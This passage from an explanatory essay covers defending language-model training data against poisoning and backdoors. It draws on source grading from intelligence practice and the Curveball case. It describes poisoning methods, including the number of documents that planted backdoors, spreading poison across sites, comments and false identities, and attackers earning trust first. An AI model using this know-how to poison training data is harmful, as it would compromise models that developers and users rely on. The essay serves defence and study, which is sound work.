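| Devices under the attacker's control | No defence | Judging items one at a time | Judging devices | Perfect detection |
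|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

Judging the devices helped a lot once the attacker controlled a fifth of them. When the attacker controlled only a tenth, it did worse than no defence, probably because it sometimes removed an honest device and lost all of that device's data. Removing one honest website by mistake would be a small loss to a language model, unless it was a major source such as Wikipedia.

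Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trusted examples. It sets aside half of each source's data for testing. When it evaluates a source, it leaves that source's data out of the test half as well as the training half. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training half alone made accuracy appear to fall from 82 to 78 per cent, because the model was now marked wrong on the poisoned test items. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A source's own data therefore shouldn't be used to test it, and provenance is needed to identify which test items to leave out.

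The method would need big changes to work for a language model. A developer can't retrain a large model once for each of several million websites. Testing groups of websites on small models would be feasible, but small models may not show the problem. Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 13 per cent of prompts in their smallest model and 93 per cent in their largest when the trigger was one that occurs in ordinary use.

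More seriously, Baracaldo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to make the model less accurate, but a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Anyone who used those tests to compare models trained with and without the attacker's documents would have judged the documents harmless.

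### What the theory guarantees

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much it helps to know which items came from the same source. They consider many sources that each supply k items. A fraction ε of the sources is malicious and can supply anything. If the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error in estimating that distribution is of order ε/√k, however many sources there are.

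Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. Suppose 10 per cent of sources are malicious and the rest honestly report tosses of a fair coin. If each source reports one toss, the malicious ones can all report heads, which raises the overall share of heads from 50 to 55 per cent. Nobody can tell which sources lied.

If each source instead reports 100 tosses, honest sources will mostly report between 40 and 60 heads, and often between 45 and 55. Reporting 100 heads would therefore expose a malicious source, but reporting 55 would not. If every malicious source reports 55 to avoid detection, the overall share of heads rises only to 50.5 per cent, so collecting 100 times as many tosses from each source cuts the damage the attacker can do to a tenth.

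This is the best theoretical argument for recording sources, and it fits Zahn and colleagues' finding that judging contributors works better than judging individual samples.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for programs that learn to predict. If an attacker controls fewer than half of the sources and each source supplies enough data, a suitable method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error without a trusted set of data.

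The same is impossible if the developer pools all the data without tracking where it came from. They cite an older theorem about an attacker who can alter each item in a single pool with probability α. No method can then guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), which is about 11 per cent when α is 10 per cent, even with unlimited data. They also show that adding more sources may not help if each one supplies only a little data.

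Both results assume that honest sources resemble one another. Qiao and Valiant measure how far this fails with a number η, the largest distance between an honest source's distribution and the true one. They prove that no method can reliably get the error below

2η + ε/√(2k),

where the error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With 10 per cent of sources malicious, the limits are:

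| Items per source | Honest sources identical (η = 0) | Honest sources slightly different (η = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

With a hundred times more data from each source, the limit in the middle column becomes ten times smaller. The limit in the last column hardly changes, because the attacker can hide among the ordinary differences between honest sources.

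Honest websites differ by far more than this. A Welsh newspaper, a cookery forum and a chemistry journal use very different words. A developer could make η smaller by comparing chemistry sites only with each other, but there are fewer sites in that group, so an attacker would need fewer fake ones to make up half of it. Most websites also supply too few pages for the √k to help much.

Computing time is another obstacle. Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, so it couldn't handle the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) looks for faster methods but still assumes that honest sources share one distribution.

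Even if all the assumptions held, a model could meet the theorems' guarantee and still contain a backdoor. The theorems limit the average error on data like that of the honest sources, and a backdoor whose trigger never appears in such data doesn't add to that average.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another defence has a guarantee that does cover backdoors. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and lets the models vote. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains, a hash function assigns each item to one part, so an added item can influence only one model.

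Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a message is spam, and the result is 650 yes to 350 no. One poisoned item can change at most one vote from yes to no, which narrows the gap of 300 by 2. An attacker who adds 149 items therefore can't change the answer, whatever their content or trigger.

How much protection this gives depends on the task. For pictures of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee at least half against nine. Recognising photographs takes more data, so models trained on small parts of the data make more mistakes and their votes are closer.

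A developer with provenance records could assign whole sources, rather than single items, to parts of the training data. An attacker with one website could then corrupt only one model, even with a million pages. If there were ten models and one site held 250 poisoned documents, nine of the models would not be trained on any of them. If the same documents were spread over many sites, each model would be trained on about 25, again fewer than the 100 that failed, though the attacker could respond by placing 2,500.

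If a developer split the training data among ten language models, each would learn from only a tenth of it, and the developer would have to run all ten to answer a question. Voting is also awkward when the answer is an essay, since no two models will write the same one. Splitting the data and voting is more realistic for small classifiers, including the quality filters that decide which documents enter the training set.

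### Sources that earn trust in order to abuse it

An attacker can exploit a reputation that others built, by buying an expired domain or timing an edit to Wikipedia, but a patient attacker can also build one. The best-known example is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements and over time gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, two of those versions contained a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

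A reliability grade is a prediction of what a source will do, based on what it has done. This works for careless sources, because careless people tend to stay careless, but it fails when someone behaves well only to earn a good grade. Jia Tan, the XZ Utils maintainer who planted a backdoor in the software in 2024, would have justifiably received a good grade in 2023 based on the record at the time.

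The scoring formula from earlier responds slowly when a reliable source starts supplying poisoned data. A source with 200 correct items out of 200 has an estimated reliability of 201/202, or 0.995. If the developer then checks ten more items, all poisoned, the estimate falls only to 201/212, or 0.95, which still looks excellent, because the formula counts them as ordinary mistakes. A developer should keep a separate rule for deliberate poisoning, so that one confirmed case overrides the estimate.

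That rule applies only after discovery. Before then, a developer can limit how much any one source contributes, whatever its grade. A limit of fewer than 100 documents would keep a single source from planting Souly and colleagues' backdoor, but it would also exclude nearly all of Wikipedia. Higher limits are more practical but offer less protection.

Carlini and colleagues recommended holding back new Wikipedia edits. Holding back new documents in this way works against vandalism, because readers can see it, but works much less well against poison that looks harmless. Having a second, independent reviewer check changes to the most heavily weighted sources would make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to fool or corrupt two people.

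Graders should also avoid making a trusted grade more valuable to attackers than it needs to be. In the table of training weights, an attacker with a trusted source needs 84 documents, while one with an ungraded source needs 2,500, about thirty times as many. Repeating trusted documents produces a better model when there is no attack, but it also gives attackers a stronger reason to spend two years earning an A, and poison is much harder to remove after training than to keep out.

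### One attacker with many names

An attacker can also make one source look like many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If a developer limits each website to 50 documents, the attacker can register five websites and place 50 on each.

False identities undermine most of the methods in this section because they count sources. Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem holds only if a majority of sources are honest. If 1,000 honest websites cover a subject, an attacker could outnumber them with 1,001 new ones, which would cost about $10,000 at $10 a domain. Voting by source fails in the same way, and Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion between sources to future work. If ten sites carry the same poisoned data, removing one changes the model very little, so each site passes a test that removes one source at a time.

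A developer can look for signs that several sites have one owner, such as shared hosting, registration on the same day or copied text, and give the whole group one letter. Careful attackers will avoid these signs, though doing so takes money and time. The developer can also put all ungraded sources into one pool with a fixed share of the training data. An attacker who opens a thousand more sites then doesn't raise the pool's total influence, but does crowd out honest newcomers. The fixed share also doesn't stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

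Comments on other people's pages are harder to deal with, because the attacker doesn't need to own any websites. Each comment appears on a different legitimate site and gets that site's letter, so one person can look like thousands of independent, reliable sources. Graf and colleagues recommend separating comments from the main text before filtering, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. In the Admiralty Code's terms, the article would keep the site's letter and an anonymous comment would get an F. Graf and colleagues found the WordPress publishing system on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its layout could separate most comments from the main text.

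Developers can more easily establish who contributors are in fine-tuning, where they may have a few hundred annotators under contract. They can check the annotators' identities before paying them and test their work against known answers. An attacker would then need a real person for each false identity. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, so these checks are worth making even for small datasets.

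## Correcting grades after a source turns out to be bad

A contributor with a verified identity and a good record can still turn out to be dishonest. Changing that contributor's letter grade takes a moment, but finding everything that relied on their earlier items takes much longer, and US intelligence agencies failed to do that before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces how his story became central to the American case for war. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence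 that the laboratories had existed.

A presidential commission and the Senate intelligence committee both found that the DIA had not properly vetted the source. The Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him, and only one American official met him before the war. The DIA's human intelligence service saw itself as a conduit for his reports. Its officials thought that analysts should judge the reports, and that the source was valid if the analysts believed the information. In the Admiralty Code's terms, they let the digit for credibility determine the letter for reliability. In *CURVEBALL Background*, the agency's director, Jacoby (2005), similarly described its role as passing questions to the foreign service and publishing the answers.

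Several people had doubts about Curveball, but the doubts did not reach everyone who used his reports.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met Curveball thought he had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts heard about the suspected drinking but kept using the reports |
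| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | The CIA's analysts of Iraqi biological weapons knew, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service believed much of his story but said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | CIA analysts still trusted the reports because they were detailed and technically accurate |
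| Autumn 2002 | A German official said privately that he might be a fabricator, according to the CIA's European division chief | The chief says he passed the warning on, but the CIA's director and deputy director deny hearing it |

People still dispute the last warning. As Prados notes, the CIA's director wrote in a memoir that the German official later denied calling Curveball a fabricator.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy. A separate letter grade for his reliability could have prevented this misunderstanding, but only if somebody had vetted him first. The estimate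 also attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, without mentioning that Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and the other sources one each.

Two CIA offices argued about Curveball in December 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans said the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed and that another source supported it. The analyst won the argument, and on 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council.

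After the invasion, CIA analysts learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He had also been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the laboratories. By the end of October 2003, the analysts who had investigated in Iraq considered his reporting entirely false. The CIA did not recall it until May 2004, partly because managers wanted to question him first.

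### The notice that stayed separate from the reports

Another source on the mobile laboratories was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the DIA. The DIA officer who questioned him suspected someone had coached him, but the agency's March 2002 report called him a "first time reporter who is considered reliable". Under the Admiralty Code, a first-time source should have received an F.

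The DIA soon concluded that he was unreliable and had invented some of his information. In May 2002 it issued a fabrication notice, a warning to everyone who received its reports. But the agency did not recall the report about the laboratories or attach the notice to the electronic copy. An analyst who found the report later had to remember the notice and recognise that it applied to this source, whose identity was not always obvious from the text.

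Analysts started using the report again in July 2002, two months after the notice. The report contributed to the October estimate and then to Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech but did not realise that some of the information came from the defector.

In October 2003, a third source, another asylum seeker, took back his story about transportable weapons facilities. When the commission reported in March 2005, the DIA still had not recalled or corrected his original report.

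The DIA has since begun reissuing a fabricator's old reports with the notice attached. That solves part of the problem, but in 2005 the agencies still had no system for recording which sources each finished assessment had used, so they could recall a report without knowing which conclusions depended on it.

### Regrading what depended on the source

The intelligence standards cover how to grade a report when it arrives, but not how to regrade reports that relied on a source analysts later discredit. The source's own reports are the easiest to find. Analysts also have to check reports that got a better credibility digit because the source seemed to confirm them, and other sources that got a better reliability letter because they agreed with it.

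Suppose the port clerk's report about the guarded crates started at even odds of being true. The clerk's good record multiplied the odds by 4, and the customs officer's separate report multiplied them by 3, giving odds of 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. If analysts then discover that the clerk has been inventing stories, they should reduce the clerk's factor to 1, which leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The clerk's report may still be true, because the customs officer's report supports it.

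The officer's record may also need correcting. If 18 of the officer's 20 earlier reports counted as correct, the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gave an estimated reliability of 0.86. If only the clerk had confirmed eight of those 18, the analysts should now treat those eight as unchecked. That leaves 10 correct out of 12, and the estimate falls to 0.79. This might change the officer's letter, which would also change the grades of further reports.

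If each grade came with a list of the items and sources behind it, a program could quickly find the grades that depend on a bad source. The date the source went bad also matters. When someone buys an expired domain, for example, only the pages saved after the sale need regrading.

A developer may have used a bad source's documents as examples of good text when training a quality filter, and a model trained on those documents may have generated examples for another dataset. Deleting the original documents leaves the filter and the generated examples in use.

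Intelligence analysts may not revise their conclusions enough even when they know a source's grade has changed. In two experiments, researchers gave analysts new information about the reliability of their sources and tested whether they changed their judgements. The first used a few pieces of intelligence and two levels of reliability, and the second used more sources and a five-point scale. The analysts were less likely to change their judgements substantially when they had more material.

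This fits the Curveball case, where analysts had a large file and kept finding reasons to believe it. But the two experiments used different reliability scales as well as different amounts of material. Lowering a source by one point on a five-point scale is a smaller change than moving it from reliable to unreliable, so it may justify a smaller revision.

### Removing what a model has learned

A program can recalculate a million grades overnight, which protects the next model a developer trains but doesn't help a model already trained on the bad documents. Training spreads each document's influence across billions of parameters that also reflect the rest of the training data, so there is no single place to delete it from.

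| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the beginning without the source | The whole training run | Poison that nobody has found stays in the data |
| Retraining from an earlier saved copy | Everything after that copy | Saves little if the documents appeared throughout training |
| Further training on clean data | Usually a small part of the run | May weaken the behaviour without removing it |
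| Machine unlearning | Usually a small part of the run | Has failed in tests on poisoned data |

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. If they go back to a checkpoint saved before the model saw the source's first document and retrain without that source, the resulting model will have learned nothing from it. This is often practical in fine-tuning, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat a fairly short process without the bad supplier's examples.

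Restarting pretraining from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of the bad data may save almost no work, because developers usually shuffle the data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a training run, the first appears on average after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4 per cent, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all of it.

A developer could hold back ungraded sources until the last fifth of training. If one turned out to be bad, removing it would mean repeating at most that fifth of the run. The drawback is that a shorter period of clean training would follow any poison in those sources, and Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

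Retraining also works only if the developer finds enough of the bad data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that even retraining from scratch required identifying most of the manipulated examples. Suppose an attacker spread 1,000 poisoned documents across forty websites and the developer traced 700 of them. The remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

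Further training on clean data is cheaper, but the results vary. Graf and colleagues removed most of a planted preference for one carmaker by fine-tuning on clean data, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training. A developer can measure progress in removing a known false claim by asking the model about it, but that won't work for a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

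Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. One simple method in effect gives the unwanted text a negative training weight, which can damage the model's other abilities if the developer overdoes it.

In the most relevant test, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) applied several practical unlearning methods to poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of the same methods had worked in other settings, so success at making a model forget a harmless passage is poor evidence that a method can remove a backdoor. Before relying on a newer method, a developer should plant a backdoor in a test model and try to remove it.

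Splitting the training data by source, as in the voting defence, would make a bad source easier to remove, though the drawbacks of that defence would remain. If ten models each learned from separate sources, the developer would retrain only the one that used the bad source, which would take about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Sometimes a developer notices a bad answer first and has to work backwards to the source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool for this, which searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's output word for word and returns results within seconds. This works well when the model repeats a distinctive false sentence. It would miss a paraphrase, and it wouldn't help trace a preference the model learned from documents that never mention that preference.

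A passage that matches a model's answer may also have had little influence on that answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text search with a method that estimates how much each document influenced a model's prediction, using a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. Text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, but those were often not the passages that most influenced the model.

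A developer should treat a trace as a lead to investigate. If it points to a website, the developer can check the site's other pages, look for copies elsewhere, and train small models with and without the site's documents. Good provenance records make the first two steps much quicker.

### Checking the graders

A grade can also be wrong because the grader made a mistake, so developers need to check the people or programs that assign grades. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, identifies three questions that intelligence agencies have used to evaluate analysis: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle considers none of them a perfect test. Developers can ask similar questions when they audit grades, and accuracy is the easiest to quantify.

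The simplest check is blind regrading, in which a second grader grades a random sample without seeing the first grades. When checking the digit, the second grader should not see the source's name or letter either. Giving some items to the original grader again a few weeks later shows whether that grader is consistent.

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when one grade is very common. In the 1968 Army exercise, 74 per cent of the grades were B2. Two people who assigned B2 to 74 per cent of reports at random would both choose it for about 55 per cent of them. An audit should therefore compare the agreement it finds with the agreement expected by chance.

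Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested how well people agree when they apply the US intelligence community's standards for written analysis in *Better Together*. Fifteen raters first spent two hours practising together and settling differences in how they understood the eight criteria. They then scored 64 reports on these criteria, which included whether each report properly described the quality and credibility of its sources. The table gives a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more consistent scores.

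| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By the usual convention, an agreement score below 0.40 is poor and a score of 0.60 or higher is good. Marcoci and colleagues therefore advise using at least three raters. They also improved agreement by dropping one vague criterion, about the use of visual information. Agreement among three raters then rose to 0.76, nearly as high as for six raters using all eight criteria.

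The raters were humanities graduates and graduate students with experience marking essays, not intelligence professionals, and the reports were about invented problems. They also scored whole reports rather than assigning Admiralty Code grades, so three raters may not be the right number for training data. Some raters complained that the criteria rewarded reports for having the right headings even when the reasoning was weak, so raters could agree on a score and still misjudge the report's quality.

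Averaging grades helps only if the graders make different mistakes. A developer would therefore learn more from combining the grades of a language model, a person and a program that looks up facts than from running the same model three times.

An auditor can test a grader's accuracy directly by adding documents with known answers to its normal work, such as a false medical claim, a surprising but true one, and five copies of one story on different websites. If the grader treats the copies as five independent sources, the auditor has found a specific fault to fix. The planted documents must look ordinary, or the grader may treat them differently. The developer also has to remove the false ones before training so that they don't poison the model.

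The last check is whether each grade is accurate. Suppose a developer defines a B source as one whose factual claims are right 85 per cent of the time. An auditor checks a random sample of 200 claims from B sources and finds that 148 are correct, which is 74 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 68 to 80 per cent. Since 85 per cent is well above that interval, graders aren't using B as the developer defined it.

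The developer can either change the number attached to B or make the graders stricter. Until then, every B source gets about two thirds more weight than it should in the weighted vote described earlier, where a source that is right 85 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.73 and one that is right 74 per cent of the time gets 1.05.

An audit of 20 claims that found 15 correct would have been too small to show this, because the interval would run from about 53 to 89 per cent, which includes 85. The sample should also cover many websites, because 200 claims from four sites mostly show how good those four sites are. The auditor should also check claims graded C. If 74 per cent of those are correct too, the two grades aren't separating better sources from worse ones.

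Random samples are good for measuring ordinary mistakes but are likely to miss rare poison. If 250 of a million documents graded B are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Planting poisoned examples is a better way to test whether graders would recognise poison, though it covers only the kinds of attack the auditor has thought of.
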